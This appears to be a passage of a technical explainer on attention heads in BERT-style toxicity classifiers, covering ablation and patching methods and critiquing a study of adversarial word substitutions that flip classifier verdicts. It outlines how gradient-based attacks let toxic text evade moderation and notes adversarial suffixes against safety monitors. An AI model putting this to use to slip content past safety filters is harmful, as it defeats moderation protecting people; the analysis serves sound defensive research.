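# Attention heads and adversarial misclassification in toxicity classifiers

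## How BERT-style toxicity classifiers work and how altered text fools them

A toxicity classifier is a model that labels a text toxic or non-toxic. News sites and platforms use such models to sort comments for human moderators, and researchers use them to measure abuse in collections too large for anyone to read. The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that works on online discussion. Its paper *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. This definition is loose enough to cover insults, swearing and hatred of a group, and reasonable people disagree about what counts as toxic.

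Many of these classifiers are versions of BERT, a small language model that Google published in 2018. They do well on ordinary comments, but changing one or two words can flip their verdict even when the meaning stays much the same. A small body of research looks for the parts of the model responsible for these errors. Researchers switch off attention heads (the parallel units in each layer that move information between words) one at a time to find which ones help the altered text fool the classifier. They then leave those heads off as a defence. The main study of this kind is *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025). Its September 2025 version and a later revision differ in their models and findings, so a number from the study is hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from.

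Perspective API, the most widely used toxicity classifier of the past decade, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw has offered the free online service, which returns a toxicity score for any text, since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, and cite a peak of 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers users no direct help in moving elsewhere. One alternative is a large language model set up as a moderator, such as Meta's Llama Guard 2, which Furniturewala and Zubiaga added in the revised version of their paper. It has 8 billion parameters, about seventy times as many as the standard BERT, so running it on every comment takes far more computation. Small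 classifiers therefore remain in use alongside large ones, and in the September 2025 version Furniturewala and Zubiaga still called BERT variants the most common and efficient choice.

### From a comment to a score

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that turns a text into a list of vectors and updates them layer by layer. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. In BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers that encodes its identity and position. The vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, 12 attention heads carry information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. BERT is an encoder, meaning that every token can draw on the text to its left and right, whereas a model built to generate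 text can draw only on what came before.

BERT learns in two stages. In pre-training, the network sees books and Wikipedia with some of the tokens hidden, and learns to fill them in. Nothing in this stage concerns toxicity. In fine-tuning, developers add one small output layer and train the whole network on labelled comments. The output layer works from a single vector. BERT places a special token, which stands for no word, at the front of every text, and the final vector of that token serves as a summary of the whole. Call it $c$. For a toxic/non-toxic decision the output layer computes

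$$z = w \cdot c + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned in fine-tuning. The number $z$ is the logit, and $p$ is the model's probability that the text is toxic. If $p$ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, the text counts as toxic. A threshold of 0.5 on $p$ is the same as a threshold of zero on $z$. (Some implementations compute one logit for each class; the difference between the two then plays the part of $z$.)

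Attention heads are of interest because the classification depends only on the summary token's vector, and tokens can affect one another only through attention. An insult in the ninth position changes the classification only if a head, or a chain of heads, carries information about it to the summary token.

Whoever runs the classifier chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones. Borkan and colleagues warn that the choice can drastically change measured results, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers using Perspective API chose the threshold separately for each study, often without reporting it.

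RoBERTa, the other encoder in this research, has the same architecture as BERT, so RoBERTa-base also has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained the model for more steps, with larger batches, on about 160 gigabytes of text instead of BERT's 16, and used a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces built from bytes. Researchers label a head by its position, counting layers and heads from zero, so L9H5 is head 5 of layer 9. The two models learned their weights separately, so there is no reason to expect L9H5 in BERT to do what L9H5 does in RoBERTa.

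### What one head adds

A head's output is a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write out the computation for BERT and RoBERTa. With slightly simpler notation, head $h$ produces for token $i$ the vector

$$\mathrm{head}_h(i) = \sum_{j} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\,\bigl(x_j W_V^{(h)} + b_V^{(h)}\bigr)\,W_O^{(h)}$$

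Here $x_j$ is the current vector of token $j$. The matrix $W_V^{(h)}$ compresses its 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O^{(h)}$ expands the result to 768 again, so each head is a narrow channel. The attention weights $\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$ set how much token $i$ takes from token $j$:

$$\alpha^{(h)}_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q^{(h)}_i \cdot k^{(h)}_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ are linear functions of the two tokens' vectors. The weight is large when the query and key point in similar directions. The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one.

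The layer then adds the outputs of all 12 heads to the vector that token $i$ already had, and normalizes the total:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\Bigl(x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \mathrm{head}_h(i)\Bigr)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Textbooks usually stack the head outputs end to end and multiply the stack by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same sum.

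Because the heads enter as separate terms in a sum, anyone with access to the model can remove one. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiply each term by a switch $\xi_h$, set to 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it. Setting the switch to 0, which is called zero ablation, still leaves a vector of 768 numbers, so the later layers can process it and the classifier produces an output without retraining.

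Ablating a head in a real classifier removes its term from the sum and also changes what the rest of the network computes. The normalization step, LN, divides by the standard deviation of the total, so removing one head slightly rescales everything else. The feed-forward network and all later layers then work on a changed input, and other heads may behave differently. Elhage and colleagues avoided these complications by leaving normalization out of their equations and studying small models with no feed-forward networks.

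Attention heads usually contribute little to a token's vector. Kobayashi and colleagues used vector lengths to measure how much of an attention block's output comes from other tokens and how much from the token's own earlier vector. On Wikipedia text, the share from other tokens averaged 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base before fine-tuning. Twelve heads split that share, so it is notable when removing one changes thousands of classifications, since a single head would not be expected to have much effect.

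### The two datasets

Furniturewala and Zubiaga ran their experiments on two collections of text that differ in almost every respect.

The first, *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), consists of 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, written by the language model GPT-3. The researchers collected 20 to 50 example sentences for each group, put several in a prompt, and had GPT-3 write more like them. They wanted implicit toxicity, which a list of bad words would miss, and 98.2% of the statements contain no slur, swearword or other explicit profanity. One benign statement is "there are so many great kind of breads in mexio" (spelling as in the original). Part of ToxiGen was adversarial even before anyone attacked it, because for 14,174 of the statements the researchers used an existing toxicity classifier's scores to steer GPT-3 towards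 toxic statements that looked benign to the classifier and benign ones that looked toxic.

Nearly all of ToxiGen's labels record which kind of prompt produced the statement, although the September 2025 version of the head study describes the dataset as annotated by humans. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested the labels by having people rate 250 statements. For statements from ordinary prompting, the raters agreed with 95.2% of the non-toxic labels but only 67.7% of the toxic ones. For statements whose generation the classifier had steered, they agreed with 92.1% of the non-toxic labels and 40.3% of the toxic ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that perhaps a third of the statements ToxiGen labels toxic would not seem toxic to a reader. BERT's 84.5% accuracy on ToxiGen in the September 2025 version therefore shows how well it predicts the kind of prompt, which is not quite the same as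 recognizing toxicity.

(The study gives the size of ToxiGen as 251,000, not 274,000. That matches the 250,951 rows of the large public file, as counted in *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023).)

The second collection consists of comments written by people, though it is unclear which dataset it is. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call it the Jigsaw dataset and describe it as comments from Wikipedia, but they cite Jigsaw's 2019 competition on unintended bias, which did not use Wikipedia. According to Jigsaw's list of public datasets, that competition used about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017, while a different competition used about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages.

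The September 2025 version reports 160,000 comments for training and 63,000 for testing, which looks like the Wikipedia competition data. It also reports a subset of 50,000 comments labeled for 24 demographic groups, and labels of that kind come from Civil Comments. Most likely, that version used the Wikipedia data for training and Civil Comments for the demographic subset. The revised version gives the natural share of toxic comments as 7.9%, almost exactly the Civil Comments figure. "Jigsaw" is therefore best read as Civil Comments wherever the paper discusses demographic groups or the natural share of toxic comments.

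The Civil Comments dataset contains comments collected from independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Up to ten people rated a typical comment, and the dataset records the proportion who found it toxic. Researchers commonly convert this proportion into a yes-or-no label by majority. Borkan and colleagues count 1,804,875 comments, of which 8.00% are toxic and 450,000 have labels for the identities they mention.

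The September 2025 version also almost certainly swaps the labels when it reports that 46,000 of its 50,000 comments are toxic and 4,000 are non-toxic. That split would make 92% of the comments toxic. Comments that mention an identity are toxic more often than the rest, but the highest rate that Borkan and colleagues list for any group is 28.38%, for comments that mention homosexuality.

### Changing a few words

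An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered slightly, intending to keep its meaning, so that a model misclassifies it. In a mild example from Furniturewala and Zubiaga, their classifier correctly labelled the comment "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" as toxic, but labelled it non-toxic when "observations" was changed to "terms". The substitution replaced a neutral word and left the insult intact, yet it moved the logit across zero.

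An attacker who has the model's weights can find such a word by calculation rather than by hand, in what is called a white-box attack. The study uses PGD BERT-Attack, which Waghela, Sen and Rakshit published in 2024. In outline, the attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the input token vectors, which shows what small shifts would increase the error fastest. The attack moves the vectors in that direction, within a fixed limit, then looks for real words close to the new positions, using a second BERT to propose candidates. A swap can shift hundreds of coordinates slightly in the direction that most increases the error, while a human reader barely notices the change.

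The attack can make the classifier label toxic text as non-toxic, as above, which lets abuse through. It can also make the classifier label harmless text as toxic, which removes legitimate speech. In the study's example, the classifier passed a complaint that "the immigration system in the USA is full of absurdities" until "USA" was changed to "us". People who want to get past a filter have a use for only the first kind of error, since few want their own harmless comments taken down. An automated attack on a test set is designed to make the classifier wrong on every comment. When 92% of the comments are harmless, most of the attack's successes will be harmless comments labelled toxic, unless toxic ones are much easier to flip.

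In the September 2025 version, the attack cut BERT's accuracy on ToxiGen from 84.5% to 2.8%. On Jigsaw, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 46.5% and BERT's from 92.85% to 78.55%. BERT's Jigsaw result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the attack succeeded on 53.5% of the Jigsaw data. If the attack had flipped that share of BERT's correct verdicts, accuracy would have dropped to about 43%. The accuracy figures and the success rate presumably refer to different sets of comments or use different definitions of success.

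To check whether the altered texts kept their meaning, Furniturewala and Zubiaga used cosine similarity, a score that compares numerical representations of two texts. For the September version, they kept only altered texts that scored above 0.95 against the original. Of the successful attacks, 54% passed this filter on Jigsaw and 19% on ToxiGen. The September version reports no check by human readers. Even the mild examples show some drift in meaning, since "terms" are not observations and lower-case "us" is also a pronoun. On ToxiGen, where many toxic labels were doubtful to begin with, an edit could easily make a statement less toxic, and the classifier's new classification would then be counted as an error even though it was correct.

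Larger models are vulnerable too. In the revised version, the same kind of attack, adapted to Llama Guard 2, succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen statements. But texts altered to fool one model often fail to fool another. Of the texts that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa, between 8.3% and 14.6% on ToxiGen and at most 3.1% on Jigsaw also changed Llama Guard 2's classification from correct to incorrect.

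### Accuracy, recall and loss

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the model labels correctly. Toxic recall is the share of truly toxic texts that it labels toxic, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly labels toxic. On balanced data like ToxiGen, accuracy is a fair summary of the other two. On data that is 8% toxic it can be badly misleading. Take 1,000 comments, 80 of them toxic, and three imaginary classifiers:

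| Classifier | Toxic comments caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 920) | Accuracy | Toxic recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything non-toxic | 0 | 0 | 92.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cautious | 40 | 18 | 94.2% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Eager | 72 | 92 | 90.0% | 90% | 10.0% |

The eager classifier catches nine in ten toxic comments but has the lowest accuracy of the three, two points below the useless one. A moderator might well prefer the eager one if people can review the false alarms.

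BERT scored 92.86% on Jigsaw in the September 2025 version, but a model that never flagged anything would have scored 92% if the test set had the same toxic share as Civil Comments. Llama Guard 2 correctly labeled 90.5% of the original Jigsaw comments in the revised version's test of whether attacks carry over, yet it recognized only about 6.5% of toxic Jigsaw comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga explain that the model's safety categories do not cover ordinary rudeness. Its low detection rate also helps explain why so few attacks carried over on Jigsaw, because an attacker has few correctly flagged comments to flip.

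The study's other measure is binary cross-entropy loss. For a text with true label $y$ (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) and predicted probability $p$ of toxicity,

$$\text{loss} = -\bigl[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

Lower loss is better, and loss depends on the model's confidence as well as the label it predicts. If the predicted probability that a toxic comment is toxic falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but accuracy does not change because both probabilities are above the threshold. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss rises only from 0.67 to 0.71, but a correct prediction becomes an error. A toxic comment given a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, as much as several dozen toxic comments at 0.90 combined. Removing a head can therefore lower the average loss without correcting any labels, if it makes the model less confident in a few of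 its mistakes.

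## What it means for a head to cause a misclassification

Suppose a toxic comment slips past a classifier, but switching off one head makes the classifier label it toxic again. One might conclude that the head caused the error, meaning that the label would have been right if the head's output had been different. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this idea of a cause to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. In Lewis's 1973 definition, an event E depends on an event C if E would happen with C and would not happen without it.

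"Without the head" has no single meaning, because a head's output has 768 numbers for each token and could have been different in endlessly many ways. Let $x$ be the original comment, $x'$ the altered one, and $z(x' \mid h \leftarrow v)$ the logit when a researcher overwrites the output of head $h$ with the value $v$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The head caused the error on $x'$, relative to $v$, if $z(x')$ falls on the wrong side of zero and $z(x' \mid h \leftarrow v)$ falls on the right side. The definition is relative to $v$ because the same head on the same comment can pass this test for one value and fail it for another.

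### What to put in the head's place

Zero ablation, which drops the head's term from the sum, uses the simplest value:

$$v = 0$$

Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, needs no second text and no averages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments but concedes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Mueller writes that researchers generally do not consider zero ablation principled, except for units whose value is normally zero. A head may add nearly the same vector for every comment, and the later layers were trained with that vector present. Zeroing the head removes this constant vector along with any information about the particular comment.

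Mean ablation keeps the constant. The replacement is the head's average output over some collection of texts $D$:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,[\mathrm{head}_h(X)]$$

As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, this deletes only the information that varies across the collection. It therefore tests whether the label would be right if the head carried nothing specific to this comment. The result depends on $D$, since an average over comments that are 8% toxic can differ from an average over a balanced set. The average may also be a value that the head never produces. In Mueller's example, the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, but their mean is at its centre.

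Resample ablation avoids that problem by taking the head's output on another text, drawn at random:

$$v = \mathrm{head}_h(X'), \qquad X' \sim D$$

One test replaces the head's output with its output on a different, randomly drawn comment and checks whether the label is then right. The replacement is a value the network actually produces, but it varies with the comment drawn, so researchers average over many draws.

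Activation patching from the unaltered text takes the head's output on the original comment:

$$v = \mathrm{head}_h(x)$$

The replacement now differs from the actual output only by what the attack did to this head. Swapping it in tests whether the classifier would label the text correctly if the attack had not changed the head's output, which is what most people would mean by saying that an attack works through a head. The method needs the two texts to line up token by token, which is easy when one word replaces another, but it fails when the new word splits into a different number of tokens.

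Furniturewala and Zubiaga use "activation patching" to mean replacing each head's output with zeros. A reader who knows the term from other work could easily mistake this for copying activations from the original comments.

Logit attribution involves no replacement. It measures how far the head's own output pushes the logit, and in which direction:

$$u_h(x') = w \cdot \mathrm{head}_h(x')$$

Here $w$ is the weight vector of the output layer and the head's output is the one at the summary token. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, connect this quantity to a standard distinction in the study of causes. The total effect of changing a head is the whole change in the logit once all later layers have processed the new value:

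$$\mathrm{TE} = z(x' \mid h \leftarrow v) - z(x')$$

A head's direct effect is the change in the classifier's score when the researcher replaces the head's output and holds every other component at its previous value. If the replacement is zero and the normalization factor stays fixed, the direct effect is $-u_h(x')$. A head that moves information between two ordinary words and writes nothing to the summary token has a direct effect of zero, even if the classification depends on that head. In BERT, repeated normalization makes the formula only approximate, especially for early heads.

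The choice of replacement makes a large difference. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is John. A replacement can do damage by deleting information the model uses or by inserting false or incoherent information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To separate these effects, they searched for the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, the loss with this constant was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. Nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the inserted value rather than the deleted information.

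Zero ablation also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one obtained by patching from a matched sentence with other names. The rank correlation was 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

Li and Janson measured damage to correct answers, but the reverse can happen on an attacked pool. Every label there starts out wrong, and there are only two labels, so a strange value that happens to flip the label counts as a repair. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of a similar false positive. A model given a corrupted text is often confident in the wrong answer, and anything that damages the model indiscriminately will reduce that confidence and look like progress.

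### A repair that has nothing to do with the attack

Zeroing can single out the wrong head, as an invented classifier with three heads shows. The contributions of heads A, B and C add up to the logit, and a positive logit means toxic. Head A responds to insults, head B contributes −1.0 to every comment, and head C responds weakly to tone. An attacker changes one word of a toxic comment, which cuts head A's contribution from +3.0 to +0.4 and leaves head B's at −1.0 and head C's at +0.3. The logit falls from +2.3 to −0.3, so the comment is classified as non-toxic.

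The last three columns give the logit on the altered comment after an intervention on one head.

| Head | Original comment | Altered comment | Average comment | After zeroing | After mean ablation | After patching from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | **+2.3** |
| B | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | **+0.7** | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| C | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

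Head B is the only head whose zeroing corrects the label. Zeroing it lowers the loss on this comment from 0.85 to 0.40, whereas zeroing head A raises the loss to 1.10. Ranking heads by how much their removal lowers the loss would therefore put B first and A last. But the attack did not change B's output, which is −1.0 on both the original and the attacked comment, so patching in the original output has no effect. Patching in A's output from the original comment restores the full +2.3.

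Zeroing B's output would have corrected the label, but the attack does not work through B. Zeroing B adds 1.0 to the logit of every comment, which is the same as lowering the threshold from 0 to −1. The classifier then labels the attacked comment toxic again, along with any harmless comment whose logit was between −1 and 0.

The reverse happens when the attack makes harmless comments look toxic. A head that pushes many comments towards the toxic label would then act like B, and switching it off would restore the correct label to harmless comments that had only just crossed the threshold. This case is relevant to the toxicity study because Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret most of their top-ranked heads as detectors of the toxic class.

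The arithmetic in the example holds for any head whose output is simply added to the logit. Patching in the head's output from the original input moves the logit by $u_h(x) - u_h(x')$, the difference that the attack made to the head. Zeroing the head moves the logit by $-u_h(x')$, removing the head's whole contribution. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for an idealized network and shows that neither quantity bounds the other.

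Zeroing can also miss heads that an attack uses. Suppose a classifier has a fixed offset of −0.4 and two heads that each contribute +1.0 on the original comment and −0.2 on the altered one. The attack moves the logit from +1.6 to −0.8. Patching in either head's contribution from the original comment raises the logit to +0.4 and restores the label. Zeroing either head raises it only to −0.6, so a search by zeroing would find neither head, even though the attack works entirely through these two.

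The effects of real heads do not simply add up, because later components respond to earlier ones. Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained on a synthetic task and found that the idealized model predicted the edited network less accurately when the network's components interacted more (rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations). The formulas are a guide to how the methods can disagree, but they will not give exact logits for BERT.

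### Necessity, sufficiency and circuits

Patching can copy a component's output in either direction between the run on the original text and the run on the altered text. Heimersheim and Nanda call it "denoising" when the output is copied from the original run to the altered one, and "noising" when it is copied from the altered run to the original. A head's original output is sufficient to restore the right label if denoising the head does so, and necessary to maintain that label if noising the head makes it wrong.

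The words "necessary" and "sufficient" switch places when we are explaining the error. If denoising succeeds, the attack's change to this head was necessary for the error, because undoing the change removes the error. If noising succeeds, the change was sufficient, because it produces the error in an otherwise unaltered comment. Head A in the invented classifier passes both tests.

In other networks, a head can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two heads both detect insults, and a signal from either is enough for a toxic label. An attack then has to weaken both. Restoring either head repairs the label, but weakening only one in the original comment doesn't change the label. Now suppose the classifier needs signals from both heads, say one for hostility and one for the person it targets, and the attack again weakens both. Weakening either head alone would have caused the error, but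 restoring only one doesn't repair it. A search that denoises one head at a time would therefore find no responsible head.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller illustrates it with two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment: the bottle would have broken even if one child had not thrown, so by Lewis's test neither child broke it. The only guaranteed remedy is to test combinations of components, but their number grows quickly. BERT-base has 144 heads but 10,296 pairs. Mueller admits that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each remains detectable. Redundancy is still a serious concern for a two-label output, because a partial contribution changes accuracy only if it moves the logit across zero.

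To explain how a network reaches its answer, researchers look for a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. A list of heads that each matter on their own does not explain this. To confirm a circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising everything outside it and checking that the model still behaves as before. This is a much stronger test than ranking heads one by one.

A head's position in the network makes its patching results harder to interpret. When researchers copy the output of a layer 9 head from the original run into the adversarial run, that output reflects the clean computation in layers 0 to 8. If the label recovers, the attack may have acted in any of those earlier layers, with the layer 9 head only passing the effect on. Path patching can help distinguish a head that passes on an earlier error from one where the error begins, because it lets a replaced output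 reach only one chosen later component.

Zeroing a head's output on altered comments provides less information than either patching test. If the classifier then labels the comment correctly, the head's output as a whole was necessary for the wrong label, given the rest of the network. This does not establish whether the attack changed the head's output, or whether that change alone would have caused the error.

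### How the rest of the network responds

Later layers have learned to process the vectors that occur in ordinary use. An intervention can produce a vector unlike any of these, and the layers' response to it may be poor evidence of how they normally work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods produce such vectors. These vectors can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the network behaves in the region around them.

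Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale for how far a replacement lies from natural values. They take a true statement and a false one that differ only in the fact asserted, and record the activation of one neuron on each. On their scale, +1 is the activation on the statement being tested, −1 is the activation on its opposite, and 0 is the midpoint. A replacement $v$ then has the dose

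$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on the one being tested. If a neuron's activation is 10 on the tested statement and 9 on its opposite, then $m = 9.5$ and $\Delta = -1$, and zero ablation amounts to a dose of −19. The two natural values are only at +1 and −1. Mean ablation lands near 0 on average, but it too can be a large dose for a pair with a small contrast.

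The same scale could describe an attack, with the original and altered comments as the pair. For head B in the invented classifier, the two activations are equal, so $\Delta$ is zero and the dose is undefined, because no multiple of a zero change would switch the head off.

Other components may also compensate for a missing one. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They used 1,209 prompts about facts. A later attention layer often contributed more after the replacement, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the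 lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, the practice of randomly switching off units in training, caused this compensation, but this model was trained without dropout.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calculates how much later components compensate when a single head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the later components have made up 0.3. The same can happen with a head that pushes towards the wrong answer. Ablating it should raise the right answer's logit, but the later components may then partly reverse the increase. Ablation can therefore understate how much a head harms as well as how much it helps.

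Ahmad and colleagues dispute that this is repair. In their account, some components always oppose an earlier component's signal, in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal removes what they were opposing. They tested 81 later components in four language models. The contributions of 68 changed reliably and almost linearly with the dose given to the earlier component, and 52 of these worked against it. The evidence covers only one task, judging statements true or false, so it does not settle the question for language models in general. Under either account, the total effect of ablating a head combines the head's own contribution with the rest of the network's response. None of these measurements comes from a fine-tuned BERT classifier, so the 70% figure should not be assumed to hold for one.

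### From acronyms to toxic comments

The head study of toxicity classifiers adapts a method from *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024). They used a much simpler task than moderation, in which GPT-2 Small had to predict the third letter of a three-word acronym. For the prompt "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the correct answer is O. They built the examples from a public list of 91,000 nouns and kept only those in which every word and every letter was a single token. They measured success as the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the other capital letters, so a positive result means the model gives the correct letter a higher logit than any other capital.

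To find the heads responsible for the answer, they first replaced the third word in each example, recorded every head's output on the changed text, and copied these outputs into the original run one head at a time. This is resample ablation with a well-chosen donor, since the two texts differ only in the word that determines the answer. The largest drops came from replacing the outputs of heads 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9, where the first number is the layer and the second the head. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

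García-Carrasco and colleagues then generated 1,000 adversarial samples, which are well-formed acronyms that GPT-2 Small gets wrong. Their algorithm used gradients, much as the attack on the toxicity classifiers does, but it could change only the third word and replace it only with a real noun. The altered toxic comments are meant to be light edits that preserve meaning, but these samples are not, because the new noun did not have to resemble the old one.

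García-Carrasco and colleagues report that A was about 6 times and S about 3 times more likely to be the correct letter in the adversarial samples than in the original data. To find the source of the errors, they applied logit attribution to the adversarial samples whose correct letter was A. All three heads contributed negatively, meaning that they pushed the model away from the right letter, and head 10.10 had by far the largest effect. Projecting its output onto each capital letter showed that it was pushing towards Q. They found the same result for the samples with S.

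This finding is more specific than a ranking of heads because it identifies a head, the inputs on which it goes wrong, and the wrong answer it favours. However, attribution captures only the direct effect, so it does not show whether head 10.10 creates the error or passes on an earlier one. García-Carrasco and colleagues also leave ways of reducing the weakness to future work, so their main experiments do not show whether changing head 10.10's output would have corrected the answers.

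Head 10.10 is also among the heads that matter most for the model's performance on the task. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report the same overlap on Jigsaw in the revised version of their paper, where a single head in each model (L9H5 in BERT, L6H1 in RoBERTa) ranks first on both unaltered and attacked comments. This overlap should not be surprising, because a head with a large influence on the output can move it far in either direction.

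The toxicity study by Furniturewala and Zubiaga follows the overall plan of García-Carrasco and colleagues, whose work it cites as a model. Both studies find the heads that matter, generate adversarial examples and look for the heads involved in the errors, but they use different interventions. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose resample ablation explicitly because zeroing takes the model away from its normal activations and can give misleading results. Furniturewala and Zubiaga zero the heads anyway. They also use zeroing on the attacked comments, whereas García-Carrasco and colleagues used attribution on their adversarial examples.

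Zeroing is a reasonable choice because Furniturewala and Zubiaga want to leave the heads off when the classifier is in use, and zeroing is the right experiment for predicting what happens then. Patching from the original comment would not work as a defence, because a moderator who receives an altered comment does not have the original. But the practical case for zeroing does not make its results evidence about how the attack works. A developer could also replace a head's output with its average, a constant that is as easy to store and insert as zero. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also had the original of every altered comment, so they could have run the patching test alongside the zeroing.

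### Helpful, harmful and irrelevant heads

Testing heads one at a time treats each head's role as fixed. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead adjust all the heads together. They multiply the output of each head by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, leave the model's own weights alone, and fit the gates by gradient descent to minimize

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

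The first term is the model's loss on the task. The second term nudges every gate slightly, towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. It uses $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the logistic function, clipped so that the term cannot outweigh the loss.

Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice, with opposite signs on the term that pushes them toward 1 (open) or 0 (closed). A head is facilitating if its gate stays near 1 even when pushed toward 0, which means that the task depends on it. A head is interfering if its gate stays near 0 even when pushed toward 1, and removing it should improve performance. A head is irrelevant if its gate moves in whichever direction it is pushed. Both fits are needed because, with only one, a gate near 1 could mean either that the task depends on the head or that the head is irrelevant.

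They applied the method to four models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks in mathematics, syntax and common sense, and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. As the labels predicted, performance fell when they switched off the facilitating heads and rose when they switched off the interfering ones. But the labels often changed between fits. On the syntax task, between 51% and 59% of heads counted as interfering in at least one of the ten fits, but at most 0.2% did so in all ten. On mathematics, the highest share that did so in all ten in any model was 1.3%. Nam and colleagues conclude that the same head can help or hinder depending on which other heads are active.

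The term "interfering head" is close in meaning to "vulnerable head", and these results make it doubtful that many heads are harmful in themselves. The comparison is limited because Nam and colleagues studied generative models on ordinary tasks, without attacked text. Their gates also shrink outputs towards zero, so the objections to replacing outputs with zero apply here too. The method would still be a useful check on a toxicity classifier. If a head's gate stayed closed in every fit on a mixture of attacked and ordinary comments, that would be better evidence of harm than the head's rank when removed alone.

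A search over heads alone can also miss the origin of an error. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, found that in four BERT-family safety classifiers, the adversarial signal forms in neurons of the early feed-forward layers before attention carries it to other tokens.

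## Crucial heads and vulnerable heads in BERT, RoBERTa and Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga search each classifier twice. They zero every attention head in turn, first on unaltered text and then on the attacked pool, which is the set of altered texts that fooled the intact model. Each time they record how the average loss changes:

$$\Delta_h(D) = L(D \mid h \leftarrow 0) - L(D)$$

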